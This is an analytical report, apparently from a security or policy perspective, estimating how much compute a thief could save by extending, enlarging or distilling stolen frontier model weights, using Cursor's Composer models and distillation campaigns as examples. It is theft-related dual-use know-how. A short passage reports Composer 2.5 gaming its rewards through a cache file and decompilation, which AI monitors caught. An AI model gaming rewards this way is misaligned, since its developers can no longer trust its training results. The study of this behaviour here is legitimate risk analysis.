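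Ord also argues that much of the gain from RL comes from teaching models to reason for longer. He compared Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 3.7, a reasoning model, with an earlier Sonnet that he assumed was its starting point. On difficult math problems, RL added 6 percentage points at the same answer length, and using up to 30 times as many tokens added another 28. Across three benchmarks, longer reasoning accounted for 63 to 92 percent of the gain. Researchers at Epoch AI had attributed about half of the gain to longer reasoning. Even after training, the thief would need extra compute for longer answers every time the model runs.

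### Ord's arguments and the models of 2026

Ord wrote before OpenAI's pre-training accelerated. Raschka takes that acceleration as evidence that pre-training is not plateauing. Better pre-training could therefore explain why models improve in many fields at once, as Ord would expect, so such gains are not a clean test of his idea about breadth.

The 2026 evidence on longer reasoning is mixed. OpenAI says in *Introducing GPT-6 Sol and Luna* that two faster and cheaper models benefit from the advances behind GPT-6 Astra, its most capable model at the time. More capable models therefore do not have to be more expensive to use with each release. But prices also depend on model size and hardware, so cheaper models do not necessarily give shorter answers.

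Yang's comparison is more direct because it held the token limit fixed. In 16 of the 20 pairs, the starting model already finished nearly all its answers within the limit used in training. RL improved reliability on physics problems in all 16, by about 3 percentage points on average, and finishing more answers contributed almost nothing to that gain.

Yang's models had already learned to reason at length before this RL began, whereas Ord measured the gain from moving from ordinary answers to long reasoning. A stolen reasoning model, like Yang's models, would already have that large gain, so further RL might add less. A thief who stole only the base model could still use RL to get that gain.

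RL has produced large improvements, such as the one from GPT-4o to o3, even though it gives the model little information for the compute it uses. Ord's figures are a better guide to why RL takes so much compute than to how good the resulting model can be.

### Did OpenAI build several models on one base?

OpenAI released GPT-4o in May 2024, o1-preview that September, o3 in April 2025 and GPT-5 in August 2025. The research firm SemiAnalysis believes that o1, o3 and the GPT-5 series all rest on base models from the GPT-4o era, as reported in *OpenAI最大预训练模型Doug曝光*, an article on the Chinese financial news site 华尔街见闻. OpenAI has never confirmed this, according to the article.

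The evidence that o3 used GPT-4o's base is fairly good, because OpenAI's own figures put the two models' pre-training losses close together. However, a new base of similar quality would produce the same result. The case is weaker for GPT-5. OpenAI's loss figures improved little up to GPT-5.2, which is consistent with an old base, but GPT-5 is a system of several models that may not all have the same origin. OpenAI may also have updated the base with continued pre-training. At least two generations after GPT-4o probably used its base or a close relative, and GPT-5 plausibly did too.

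If SemiAnalysis is right, someone who stole GPT-4o's base model in May 2024 would have had the starting point for OpenAI's best reasoning models of at least the next 15 months. They would still have had to work out the RL methods, build the tasks and pay for the compute.

DeepSeek's record suggests that a developer with fewer chips could have stayed fairly close to OpenAI. DeepSeek released R1 four months after o1-preview. It released V3.2, which it rated about level with GPT-5, four months after GPT-5, though by then it had also updated its base model.

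The same theft would be worth much less in late 2026. According to the SemiAnalysis memo quoted by 华尔街见闻, OpenAI had overcome its pre-training problems, as its loss figures also suggest, and was working on a much larger model. A better base is also likely to gain more from RL. In Khatri and colleagues' study, Scout passed the 8-billion-parameter model's final performance using a sixth of the RL compute, and its ceiling was higher. If newer frontier bases have a similar advantage, a thief with an old base would need several times as much RL compute to reach the same level, and the victim's model could keep improving after the thief's had levelled off.

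## Cursor's Composer models as a lawful example

Cursor released two coding models, Composer 2 and Composer 2.5, in March and May 2026. Both start from Kimi K2.5, whose weights Moonshot AI had published for anyone to download. Cursor lawfully took a complete set of weights and paid for more training, as a thief would do with a stolen model. It has also disclosed enough to estimate what the training cost and what it achieved.

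After users spotted references to Kimi, Cursor confirmed that it had built Composer 2 on Moonshot's Kimi technology, according to eWeek's *Cursor AI Admits Composer 2 Was Built on Moonshot’s Kimi Tech* (2026). Moonshot did not object. Willison (2026) quotes its statement that Cursor used the model through Fireworks AI under an authorised commercial partnership.

### The base model

Cursor compared Kimi K2.5 with two other open models, GLM-5 and DeepSeek-V3.2. It tested their coding knowledge, how well they kept track of a file through many edits, and how well they predicted Cursor's private code. Kimi scored highest on coding knowledge, with 83.2 percent, and DeepSeek did best on the other two tests. Cursor chose Kimi for its general strength and because it ran efficiently on Cursor's systems. It ignored benchmarks for coding agents because RL changes those abilities so much that the starting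 score predicts little. A thief has to work with whatever model it can get.

Kimi K2.5 was already an extension of an older model. According to *Kimi K2.5* (2026), Moonshot trained Kimi K2 on about 15 trillion tokens of text, then trained the same network on about 15 trillion more tokens of mixed text and images. The checkpoint it published had also been through post-training. Unless Moonshot privately supplied an earlier checkpoint, Cursor therefore started from a finished model, as a thief probably would. INTELLECT-2's instability suggested that further RL on a finished model might go badly, but Cursor got large gains, possibly because it did a lot of ordinary next-token training first.

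### Two stages of training

That first stage was continued pre-training, mostly on code. Cursor used most of this stage's compute on sequences of 32,000 tokens, then trained more briefly on sequences of up to 256,000, and finished with a short round of supervised fine-tuning on coding tasks. In Sequoia Capital's interview *How Cursor Trained Composer on Fireworks*, Composer 2's research lead, Federico Cassano, says the amount of training was almost on the scale of pre-training. He says the model learned about code libraries and common patterns at this stage, which gave RL a wider range of behaviour to refine.

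Cursor tested the link between continued pre-training and RL on a smaller Qwen model with 30 billion parameters. It gave three copies different amounts of continued pre-training, then the same kind of fine-tuning and an identical RL run. The copies that predicted code better after fine-tuning also earned higher rewards in RL. Because all three had the same number of RL steps, the better copies may only have learned faster, and might not reach higher rewards in a longer run. Even so, the result suggests that a thief whose RL run is levelling off could try more pre-training before abandoning the base model.

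In the RL stage, Composer 2 worked on coding tasks in copies of Cursor's product, with the same tools that users' agents have. Cursor trained all the weights rather than an adapter, and never repeated a task. As the model improved, the training program gave it harder tasks more often.

Some tasks were too long for Composer 2 to process at once, so it learned to summarise its work and continue from the summary. RL gave every part of the work, including the summaries, the same final score, so it also taught the model which details to keep.

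### What Composer 2 gained

The *Composer 2 Technical Report* compares Composer 2 with its base model and with OpenAI's GPT-5.4 on three sets of coding tasks. Where the table gives two scores, the first comes from Cursor's harness (the software that gives a model its tools and instructions) and the second comes from the model's developer.

| Benchmark | Kimi K2.5 | Composer 2 | GPT-5.4 |
|---|---|---|---|
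| CursorBench | 36.0 | 61.3 | 63.9 |
| Terminal-Bench | 47.3 / 50.8 | 61.7 | 66.5 / 75.1 |
| SWE-bench Multilingual | 65.1 / 73.0 | 73.7 | 76.8 |

Composer 2's gain over its base model depends heavily on the benchmark. On SWE-bench Multilingual, a set of bug fixes in public software projects, it gained 8.6 points in Cursor's harness, but only 0.7 points if Moonshot's figure for the base model is right. On Terminal-Bench, a broader set of command-line tasks, it gained 10.9 to 14.4 points.

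The largest gain, 25.3 points, was on Cursor's own benchmark, CursorBench, which takes its tasks from the work of Cursor's engineers. The requests are short and vague, and a typical solution changes 181 lines of code, compared with 7 to 10 in the SWE-bench sets. These tasks are probably closer to real work than the public ones. But Composer 2 had trained extensively with Cursor's tools, while Kimi K2.5 was using them for the first time. Part of the gain must reflect familiarity with those tools, which would help little if someone used the model outside Cursor.

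Cursor also measured best-of-K, a score like pass@k, and found that it rose during RL along with the average. In *A technical report on Composer 2*, Rush takes this as a sign that the model was learning new ways to solve problems. However, when K is small, best-of-K can also rise because the model becomes more reliable at tasks it could already solve. If RL raises the chance of success on each attempt from 5 to 20 percent, the chance of at least one success in eight attempts rises from 34 to 83 percent. Cursor's result does show that extra attempts still helped after RL, so the model's outputs had not become too uniform for that.

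### What the extension cost

Lee Robinson, a Cursor executive, said that only about a quarter of the compute behind the final Composer 2 model came from the base, according to eWeek. Cursor's *Introducing Composer 2.5* puts the additional training for that model at 85 percent of total compute, which leaves 15 percent for the base. Cursor's own training therefore took about three times as much compute as the base for Composer 2, and about 5.7 times as much for Composer 2.5.

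Converting these ratios into FLOP requires the base model's compute, which has to be calculated from Moonshot's figures. The estimate assumes that the base includes both rounds of pre-training, since Kimi K2.5 is the product of both. With 32 billion active parameters and about 30 trillion tokens, those rounds took 6 × 3.2 × 10¹⁰ × 3 × 10¹³, or roughly 6 × 10²⁴ FLOP, half as much as the invented model's pre-training. If Cursor counted only one of the two rounds, its own training took half the compute shown in the table.

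| | Composer 2 | Composer 2.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Base as a share of total compute | 25% | 15% |
| Cursor's own training, in FLOP | 1.8 × 10²⁵ | 3.4 × 10²⁵ |
| H100-hours at 28% utilisation | 18 million | 34 million |
| H100-hours at 10% utilisation | 51 million | 95 million |
| Time on 10,000 H100s | 2½ to 7 months | 5 to 13 months |

The lower estimates are probably closer. If the continued pre-training of Composer 2 used 15 trillion tokens, or about 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP, the remaining 1.5 × 10²⁵ FLOP would be enough for 59 trillion tokens of rollouts by the 8NT formula. That is nearly twice as many tokens as Moonshot used for both rounds of pre-training, which seems too many. Cursor may have counted chip time instead of FLOP, in which case the 28 percent row is already correct. Very long rollouts also need extra arithmetic that the formula omits.

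Even by the lower estimates, a thief with a small cluster of 1,000 H100s would need two years to match the compute used to train Composer 2 and almost four to match that of Composer 2.5. By the savings formula, starting from Kimi saved Cursor 25 percent of the total compute for Composer 2 and 15 percent for Composer 2.5.

### More gains from the same weights

Composer 2.5 came out about two months after Composer 2 and started from the same Kimi checkpoint. Cursor used a different optimizer, so it seems to have repeated the continued pre-training rather than building on its earlier run.

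Composer 2 had begun to solve most of its training tasks, so Cursor created 25 times as many synthetic ones for its successor. In one method, an agent removes a feature from a working program that has a large set of tests, and the model being trained must rebuild the feature until the tests pass. A thief could make such tasks from public code. Cassano says Cursor bought no environments from outside suppliers, partly because GitHub, a site where programmers share code, has a huge number of projects to build them from.

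Making tasks on this scale let Composer 2.5 find ways to earn rewards without doing the intended work. In one case, it used a leftover cache file to work out what a deleted function had looked like. In another, it decompiled a program to reconstruct a missing interface. Cursor found these shortcuts with AI monitoring tools, and a thief would need something similar to avoid using chip time to train its model to cheat.

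Cursor also changed how the model received feedback. A single score at the end of a rollout with hundreds of thousands of tokens does little to identify a mistake in the middle. For selected mistakes, Cursor inserted a hint at the point of the mistake, such as a list of the available tools, and computed the model's token probabilities with the hint. It then trained the model to give similar probabilities without the hint. This supplies much more information than one bit per rollout, so Toby Ord's argument that RL is inefficient is weaker where developers can write useful hints.

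The new model used 1.9 times as much additional compute as Composer 2 and improved on all three benchmarks. The CursorBench scores below come from a newer version with harder tasks. The rival models' scores depend on how long they are allowed to reason, and the table gives each model's best score.

| Benchmark | Composer 2 | Composer 2.5 | Claude Opus 4.7 | GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CursorBench 3.1 | 52.2 | 63.2 | 64.8 | 64.3 |
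| Terminal-Bench 2.0 | 61.7 | 69.3 | 69.4 | 82.7 |
| SWE-bench Multilingual | 73.7 | 79.8 | 80.5 | 77.8 |

These gains show that the Kimi weights still had room to improve after Composer 2. An outside ranking also supports the gains. *Cursor Fits Its Model to Its Agent* notes that Composer 2.5 came third on a coding-agent index from the testing company Artificial Analysis.

On Terminal-Bench, however, further training on the same weights let Cursor keep up with one generation of OpenAI's progress but not narrow the gap. Going by OpenAI's own scores, Composer 2 was 13.4 points behind GPT-5.4, and Composer 2.5 was 13.4 points behind GPT-5.5.

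### Why Cursor started again from scratch

In April 2026, between the two releases, Cursor announced a partnership with SpaceX to train larger models. Cursor wrote that it had wanted to push its training much further but had been "bottlenecked by compute". By Cassano's account, Cursor had tens of thousands of chips, while the big labs had millions. He also said that large single clusters were hard to find on the market. Cursor could generate rollouts at several sites, but it still needed one cluster to update the weights.

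Cursor chose an open base model mainly for speed. Cassano explains that learning to pre-train a model first would have delayed a useful product for a long time. Starting with an existing base let Cursor release models while it built up its skills, and he hoped that later versions would use Cursor's own base model.

In a talk summarised in AI Engineer's *Recursive Model Improvement* (2026), Robinson said Cursor changed course because it wanted a bigger and smarter model, control over every part of its training, and abilities beyond coding. More RL on Kimi could not easily provide these. The *Composer 2 Technical Report* had already noted that the model was probably smaller than proprietary models of similar ability.

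When it released Composer 2.5, Cursor said that it was training a significantly larger model from scratch with SpaceXAI, using ten times as much total compute. If that means ten times the compute used for Composer 2.5, including its base model, the new model took around 4 × 10²⁶ FLOP. At 28 percent utilisation, that is 400 million H100-hours, or four and a half years on 10,000 H100s. SpaceX's Colossus 2 data centre, which Cursor says has the computing power of a million H100s, could do it in 17 days if the whole site were used only for this.

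### What became of the larger model

In June, Cursor's chief executive, Michael Truell, previewed a general-purpose model with 1.5 trillion parameters. According to 智东西's *刚被马斯克收购，Cursor甩出1.5万亿参数“核弹* (2026), he said Cursor and SpaceX had trained it from scratch on more than 100,000 chips and would release it within weeks. On 8 July, the two companies released Grok 4.5. Cursor has not explicitly said it is the model announced in May, but the descriptions match. Cursor calls Grok 4.5 the first model it trained with SpaceXAI and says that it started from a newly pre-trained base, which was then trained on trillions of tokens of Cursor's data.

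Grok 4.5 nearly matched the leading models on Terminal-Bench, which Composer had not done. SpaceXAI's *Introducing Grok 4.5* (2026) reports a score of 83.3 percent on Terminal-Bench 2.1, compared with 83.4 for GPT-5.5 and 84.3 for Anthropic's Fable. On DeepSWE, another set of software tasks, Grok 4.5 scored 62 percent when each model ran in its own developer's harness, 2 points behind GPT-5.5. On a newer version that an outside company ran with one harness for all models, it scored 53 percent, 14 points behind. A new base and far more compute brought Cursor closer to the leaders on some tests, but it did not match them overall.

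There is no CursorBench comparison because Cursor accidentally included an old copy of its code in the training data. Cursor's *Introducing Grok 4.5* says this gave the model an advantage of unknown size.

SpaceX completed its purchase of Cursor on 14 August, which gives Cursor access to the world's largest fleet of AI chips, according to Cursor (2026). When Cursor released Grok 4.5, it promised more models of Composer 2.5's smaller size but did not say whether they would still use Kimi.

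### How a thief's position would differ

Cursor trained Composer 2 on Nvidia's B300s, which export controls would deny to a thief subject to them. These chips belong to the Blackwell generation, which followed the H100, and Cursor wrote its own software to use their 4-bit and 8-bit arithmetic. H100s have no hardware for 4-bit arithmetic, so a thief using them could not get the same speed by copying this method.

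Cursor also had a narrow aim. Cassano says the team cared only about software engineering inside Cursor and wanted to devote the model's whole capacity to it. All three benchmarks for the Composer models test coding, so they don't show whether the training made the models better or worse at anything else. A thief could use this strategy only to build a model that is next-generation in coding.

Some of Cursor's data came from its users, who rate answers and leave comments. Cursor can also use signs of whether users were satisfied to update its live models every few hours. A thief that ran a popular coding product could collect similar data, but most thieves would have to rely on public code and synthetic tasks. Cursor has not disclosed the additional training data for Composer 2.5, so it is hard to judge how much worse the models would have been without user data.

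The quality of the base model matters most. Kimi K2.5 was well below the frontier, at least on Cursor's own CursorBench, where it scored 36.0 and GPT-5.4 scored 63.9. Composer 2's training brought it close to a level that other developers had already reached. A stolen frontier model would start near that level, so the thief could skip most of the training Cursor did. But the thief would then have to add abilities that perhaps no released model had, using tasks that challenge even the best available model. Cursor's 25-point gain is therefore a poor guide to how much a thief could improve a frontier model, though the compute it used gives a better idea of the scale of effort involved.

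### Smaller extensions

Other developers have extended open models with much less compute. Prime Intellect built INTELLECT-3 on GLM-4.5-Air-Base, an open base model with 106 billion parameters. It used at most 512 H200s for the fine-tuning and RL. Even running all of those chips continuously for two months would take only 750,000 chip-hours, 4 percent of the lower estimate for Composer 2. Senghaas and colleagues report that INTELLECT-3 performs best for its size in math, code, science and reasoning, and outperforms many larger models. A thief with a few hundred chips could manage a project like this, but only with a model about a tenth the size of Kimi.

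Moonshot's extension of K2 into K2.5 is closer to what a thief would face, both in scale and because American export controls also restrict Chinese developers. The second 15 trillion tokens took about 2.9 × 10²⁴ FLOP, or 2.9 million H100-hours at 28 percent utilisation, which is four months on 1,000 H100s. This training taught a text model to work with images and video. RL on visual tasks then slightly improved its results on text as well, for example raising its score on GPQA-Diamond, a set of difficult science questions, from 84.3 to 86.4 percent. A thief would have to assemble its own code and data before starting those four months of training, whereas Moonshot could reuse what it had prepared for K2.

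## Training a successor model from stolen weights

Cursor eventually stopped using Kimi's weights and trained on a new base model, and a thief whose stolen model had stopped improving would similarly need a new base. In the earlier example, training a successor with 200 billion active parameters from scratch on 40 trillion tokens took 4.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP, or 48 million H100-hours. To shorten the run, the thief could enlarge the old weights, train the new model to imitate the old one, or use the old model to write and grade training material.

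Enlarging and imitation mostly carry over what the stolen model has already learned, which roughly limits how much compute they can save. Two models of somewhat different sizes reach about the same pre-training loss with the same compute, as long as neither is far from the most efficient balance of size and data. The successor would therefore match the stolen base after about 1.2 × 10²⁵ FLOP, the compute used to pre-train the stolen model, which is 10 trillion tokens into the successor's 40-trillion-token run. Even if the thief could reach that point using no compute, it would save only 12 million H100-hours, a quarter of the total. For a successor that needed ten times the stolen model's compute, the saving would be a tenth.

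### Enlarging the old weights

Upcycling adds experts to an existing model. It originally meant turning an ordinary model into a mixture-of-experts model, but the same method works on a model that already has experts. The thief duplicates every expert and adjusts the routing so that each token still passes through one copy of each expert it used before, which makes the enlarged model behave like the original at first. As training continues, the copies receive different tokens and begin to specialise.

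For the invented model, doubling the experts would give nearly 2 trillion weights but leave only 100 billion active. Training on a token would take no more arithmetic than before, so 5 trillion tokens would take 3 million H100-hours. Memory is the main obstacle. Full training would need about 32 terabytes, the memory of 400 H100s, not counting intermediate results.

Layer stacking makes a model deeper by repeating its layers, for example from 60 to 120. If each layer acts twice, the outputs get worse and the thief has to repair them with training. The thief can avoid this by setting the last matrix in each copied layer to zero. Every layer adds its result to a running total that passes through the network, so the copies add nothing at first and the 120-layer model starts with exactly the old outputs. Stacking doubles the active parameters, which doubles the arithmetic for each token.

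A model enlarged in either way starts at the stolen model's loss instead of from random weights, so at best it saves the full 12 million H100-hours. It may save less, because the copies start out so similar that the model could use its extra capacity poorly, and because a model trained from scratch might catch up in a long enough run. Enlargement also keeps most of the old architecture. A thief with few chips might prefer an architecture like DeepSeek-V4's, which needs far less memory for long rollouts, but the old weights would not fit it.

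### Distilling into a new architecture

Distillation works across architectures because the new model, called the student, learns from the outputs of the old one, the teacher. The thief runs ordinary text through both. At each position, the student learns to match the teacher's probabilities for every possible next token. The loss is:

L = −Σ p(a) × ln q(a)

Here p(a) is the teacher's probability for token a, q(a) is the student's, and the sum covers the whole vocabulary. Suppose the teacher gives three tokens probabilities of 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1, and the student gives them 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. The loss is 0.89, and it falls to its minimum of 0.80 when the student's probabilities match the teacher's. Ordinary training uses only the token that came next in the text, so the student would need many similar passages to learn that the other two were plausible. The method is simplest if both models divide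 text into the same tokens.

The teacher has to process all the text too. With N_S and N_T as the active parameters of student and teacher, and D as the number of tokens, the cost is:

FLOP ≈ (6N_S + 2N_T) × D

Running the teacher adds 17 percent to the compute needed to train the 200-billion-parameter successor, so distillation saves compute only if the successor needs less than 86 percent as many tokens as it would without the teacher. For a student with only 20 billion active parameters, running the teacher would take more arithmetic than training the student.

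The thief could store the teacher's probabilities and use them to train several students, but the probabilities for 2.5 trillion tokens of text would fill 750 petabytes, assuming a vocabulary of 150,000 tokens and 2 bytes for each probability. Keeping only the 100 most likely tokens at each position would reduce that to about 1.5 petabytes.

Busbridge, Shidani and colleagues (2025), in *Distillation Scaling Laws*, compared distillation with ordinary training. They trained students and teachers with 143 million to 12.6 billion parameters on up to 512 billion tokens. Distillation was more efficient only if the teacher already existed or had other uses, and if the student's training stayed below a threshold that rose with the student's size. A developer who had to train a teacher for just one student got better results by spending all the compute on training the student directly.

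Theft meets the first condition, since the victim has already trained the teacher. The second condition is harder to judge for a frontier model. The threshold grows with size, which favors the thief, but the successor in the example is 16 times larger than the largest model in the study and trains on about 80 times as many tokens.

With enough data or compute, ordinary training always caught up with distillation. In the formula Busbridge and colleagues fitted, a student of unlimited size and training only matches the teacher's loss, whereas ordinary training is not limited by the teacher's loss. A better teacher could also produce a worse student if the student was too weak to imitate it. This "capacity gap" should matter less for a large successor than for a small copy. A thief would therefore do best to distil early in the run and switch to ordinary training as the successor approached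 the stolen model's level.

### Transferring skills learned through RL

Distillation can also transfer the skills that a stolen model learned through RL. The simplest method trains the student on the teacher's written solutions, but these rarely contain the kinds of mistakes the student makes, so the student does not learn to recover from them. In on-policy distillation, the student generates the rollouts and the teacher scores every token. The reward for a token is the logarithm of the teacher's probability for it minus the logarithm of the student's. If the student gave a token a probability of 0.4 and the teacher gave it 0.01, the reward is −3.7, and training makes that token less likely.

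Thinking Machines Lab's *On-Policy Distillation* reports a comparison by Alibaba's Qwen team. A small model that had already trained on a teacher model's examples solved 55.0 percent of the problems in AIME 2024, a mathematics competition. Reinforcement learning raised its score to 67.6 percent in 17,920 GPU-hours, while on-policy distillation from the same starting point raised it to 74.4 percent in 1,800 GPU-hours.

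Thinking Machines Lab then took an 8-billion-parameter model from 60 to 70 percent on the same test with about 1.7 × 10²⁰ FLOP, including the teacher's compute. It estimated that reaching 70 percent by training on more written solutions would have taken 9 times as much compute if the solutions already existed and 30 times as much if the teacher had to write them. The lab didn't run that longer training, but extrapolated its result.

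These comparisons leave out the compute used for the teacher's own RL, which a developer has to spend at some point but a thief does not.

According to Hugging Face's *Distillation in 2026 (so far)* (2026), many frontier developers train separate RL specialists from one base model, then use them as teachers in on-policy distillation to combine their skills in a single model. Nvidia used more than ten such teachers for Nemotron 3 Ultra. A thief could follow these published recipes and use the stolen model as one of the teachers.

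### What a successor would cost

Suppose distillation brings the 200-billion-parameter successor to the stolen base model's level with 2.5 trillion tokens instead of the usual 10 trillion. Training the student and running the teacher takes 3.5 × 10²⁴ FLOP in total. The successor then trains on the remaining 30 trillion tokens without distillation.

Suppose the successor also needs the skills that a model learns from an RL run on 5 trillion tokens of rollouts. For a model of this size, the run takes 8 × 10²⁴ FLOP, or 22 million H100-hours at 10 percent utilisation. If the Qwen team's ratio holds, on-policy distillation from the stolen model takes a tenth as many, or 2.2 million H100-hours.

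| Stage | From scratch, H100-hours | With the stolen model, H100-hours |
|---|---|---|
| Reaching the stolen base's level | 12 million | 3.5 million |
| Remaining pre-training | 36 million | 36 million |
| Acquiring the stolen model's RL skills | 22 million | 2.2 million |
| Total | 70 million | 42 million |
| Time on 10,000 H100s | 9½ months | Just under 6 months |
| Time on 1,000 H100s | 8 years | Almost 5 years |

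The stolen model saves about 40 percent of the chip time, and 70 percent of that saving comes from RL. The estimate depends much more on the assumed tenfold saving on RL than on the guess about distillation tokens. If the student needed 5 trillion tokens instead of 2.5 trillion, the total would rise by only 3.5 million H100-hours. The tenfold figure comes from a small student and a short mathematics test, and it might not hold for long coding tasks.

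With this compute, the thief gets a model with a better base and roughly the skills the stolen model learned through RL. The victim's next release will probably have a better base and more RL training, so the thief may still need a large RL run to match it.

### Synthetic data and grading

The stolen model can also improve the data and feedback used to train the successor. *Adversarial Distillation* (2026), from the Washington think tank CNAS, describes how developers increasingly use their own models to write problems, solutions and scenarios for the next generation. They also use models to remove duplicates and errors from existing text and to grade rollouts.

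Writing takes far more chip time than reading because chip utilisation is so low during generation. The table assumes 3 percent utilisation for writing, as in the earlier RL example, and 28 percent for the other tasks.

| Task | H100-hours per trillion tokens |
|---|---|
| Stolen model reads and scores text | 200,000 |
| Stolen model writes text | 1.9 million |
| Successor trains on text | 1.2 million |

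Generating a trillion tokens with the stolen model would therefore take more chip time than training on them. If the thief kept only the one solution in four that passed a test, generation would take 7.5 million H100-hours per trillion tokens kept. Filtering human-written text takes much less compute, though the thief might have to process several tokens for each one kept. A thief with few chips would probably use the model to generate only material that is scarce on the web, such as complete solutions to hard programming tasks.

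Toby Ord's *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (Forethought, 2025) describes two ways to get better training data from an existing model. A developer can let the model reason for a long time about a problem, check the result, and train the next model on the successful solutions. In fields with no reliable check, the model could write many essays, edit them over several rounds and keep the best. The second method depends on the model's own judgement, so the successor could inherit errors that the stolen model fails to recognise.

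The stolen model could grade work during RL that no simple program can check. CNAS gives the example of converting a whole codebase to another programming language without losing any features, which only a very capable model can grade. Reading 5 trillion tokens of rollouts would take 1 million H100-hours, less than 5 percent of the compute for the successor's RL run. Graders that reason before giving a score use more compute. Judging a solution is often easier than finding one, so the stolen model could usefully grade a somewhat stronger successor, but the successor might learn to exploit the grader's mistakes.

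### Weights compared with a public interface

A developer can also distil a rival's model without its weights, by sending prompts through the public interface and training on the answers. In February 2026, Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of doing this with more than 16 million exchanges through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. Anthropic told US senators in June that Alibaba had carried out nearly 29 million more exchanges, according to Constantin's *Anthropic accuses Alibaba of running largest distillation campaign against Claude* (2026).

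By September the numbers were much larger. Begeek's *La Chine au cœur de cinq campagnes visant à distiller Claude* (2026) reports that Anthropic had identified five campaigns totaling nearly 200 million exchanges. ThePrint reports that Alibaba accounted for more than 151 million of these between May and July, with a peak of almost 3 million a day. That period overlaps with the one in the June accusation, so the two counts for Alibaba should not be added.

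The thief's first advantage over these companies is access to the teacher's probabilities. A public interface usually returns only text, or at most the probabilities of a few likely tokens. A student can still learn to match the teacher from written answers, because they are sampled from the same probabilities, but it needs more answers than it would if it had the probabilities themselves. On-policy distillation is harder still for an outsider, because the teacher has to score the student's text token by token, and interfaces to closed models generally do not offer this. The tenfold saving over RL is therefore mainly available to someone who holds the weights.

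The thief can also read the model's full reasoning, which developers often hide from users. OpenAI's *Disrupting a coordinated model-distillation campaign* describes operators who manipulated the company's models into reproducing this reasoning. Nobody can ban the thief's account, replace the model with a weaker one or alter its answers to make them less useful for training.

However, the outsider may be better off on volume, because the victim's chips generate the text. CNAS cites an estimate by Nathan Lambert of the Allen Institute for AI that the first 16 million exchanges contained 150 billion to 400 billion tokens. Generating that many tokens with the invented model would take 280,000 to 750,000 H100-hours, or 12 to 31 days on 1,000 H100s. If the exchanges in the September count were as long, 200 million of them would contain 1.9 trillion to 5 trillion tokens, which would take the same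 chips between five months and just over a year to generate. The real total may be lower, because ThePrint reports that Moonshot and DeepSeek allegedly passed live customer conversations through Claude, and these could be much shorter.

A thief with few chips would therefore get the most from the stolen model by using it to compute token probabilities for existing text. The compute needed to generate 1 trillion tokens could instead process more than 9 trillion tokens this way. The thief might also buy answers from public models and use the stolen model to check them.

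### How much capability the campaigns transferred

The exchange counts measure how much text left the developers' servers, not how much the Chinese models improved. A September advisory from the NSA, CISA and FBI, *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (2026), goes further, calling distillation the core of six companies' development strategy and asserting that it significantly shortened their development times. It also lists which American models each company allegedly used. A November report from the House Homeland Security Committee and the House select committee on China likewise found that much of China's apparent progress depends on extracted capabilities.

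Parts of the advisory's list are hard to reconcile with release dates. It names GPT-5 among the models that DeepSeek distilled by mid-2025 to train R1 and V3, but GPT-5 came out in August 2025, seven months after R1. The list may refer to later versions of DeepSeek's models, but distilling GPT-5 cannot explain how the original R1 became capable.

CNAS argues that the volume alone suggests a large effect. It concludes that each company's share of the tokens covered by the February accusation would be far larger than the roughly 6.4 billion that Epoch AI estimates DeepSeek used for R1's supervised fine-tuning. That would be true if the shares were equal, but they were very uneven. SCSP's *China's Adversarial AI Distillation of US Frontier Models* lists over 13 million exchanges for MiniMax, 3.4 million for Moonshot and only 150,000 for DeepSeek. At Lambert's average lengths, DeepSeek's exchanges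 contained 1.4 billion to 3.8 billion tokens, fewer than R1's fine-tuning set. MiniMax's would have contained at least 120 billion, enough for a substantial amount of training.

Measuring the effect of distillation directly would require training the same Chinese model twice, with and without the distilled data. CNAS notes that outsiders lack the models and data, and that the runs would cost hundreds of millions of dollars. It cites limited tests by Epoch AI in which distillation meaningfully improved scores on specific benchmarks.

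Overall capability scores don't settle the question either. SCSP plots the gap between the best American and Chinese models on an index of more than 50 benchmarks. The gap shrank from about 26 points in September 2023 to 3 in January 2025, then grew to about 9 by November 2025, although the alleged campaigns continued throughout that year. In a later comparison, Kimi K3 trailed Claude Fable 5 by 5 points. Chinese developers' own engineering could account for much of the narrowing, and SCSP acknowledges that benchmarks cannot separate its effect from that of the alleged campaigns.

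The accusations also come from companies and governments with an interest in the dispute. *Anthropic's 'distillation' claims against Chinese firm lack substance* (Chen and Zhang, 2026), an article in a Chinese state newspaper, quotes a former research head at the Chinese AI company SenseTime who calls the accusations an attempt to hold back a competitor. He is right that distillation is standard practice, but this does not answer the charge about fraudulent accounts. The campaigns probably gave the accused companies useful training data, especially for coding and tool use, but nobody has published a credible estimate of how much capability they gained.

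### Can a student surpass its teacher?

A common objection to training a successor by imitating the stolen model is that a student model rarely surpasses its teacher without new information. Even perfect imitation would only reproduce the stolen model, and the thief wants a better one.

Bao, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling properties of same-family on-policy distillation*, tested this with Qwen2.5 models of five sizes, from 0.5 to 14 billion parameters. They trained a teacher of each size with RL on math problems, then used on-policy distillation on all 25 teacher-student pairs. In all ten pairs where the teacher was smaller than the student, the student's best score was higher than its teacher's.

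The larger students already knew more than their smaller teachers from their own pre-training, and the teachers' feedback taught them to use that knowledge on these problems. The 14-billion-parameter student scored 77.7 percent with the smallest teacher and 87.3 percent with a teacher of its own size. The second score was within half a point of what the student could achieve through RL directly. With the smallest teacher, the student beat that teacher's own score but fell about 10 points short of full RL.

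Bao and colleagues fitted a formula in which doubling the student's size while keeping the same smaller teacher multiplies the student's remaining errors by about 0.81. If a student the size of the stolen model failed 20 percent of a set of problems, a successor twice as large might fail 16 percent. This extrapolates far from results on small models and school-level and competition math, but it suggests that the stolen model's RL skills could improve a little when transferred to a better base model.

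The thief would have to stop training at the right time, because in some runs the student's accuracy began to fall while its agreement with the teacher kept rising. This was clearest with the smallest teachers. Training the student on the teacher's written answers first also made the results worse, and the harm grew with the gap in ability between the two models. A thief with a much stronger base model might therefore do better to skip that stage.

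One variation tries to transfer only what RL changed. *Weak-to-Strong Generalization via Direct On-Policy Distillation* (2026) rewards a token according to how much RL raised or lowered the teacher's probability for it, so the student does not also learn the teacher's general weakness. Bao and colleagues found that this kind of reward gave a higher peak gain in 12 pairs of models. The advantage was concentrated among pairs with smaller teachers. The method requires both the finished teacher and a copy from just before RL, and a thief may not have both.

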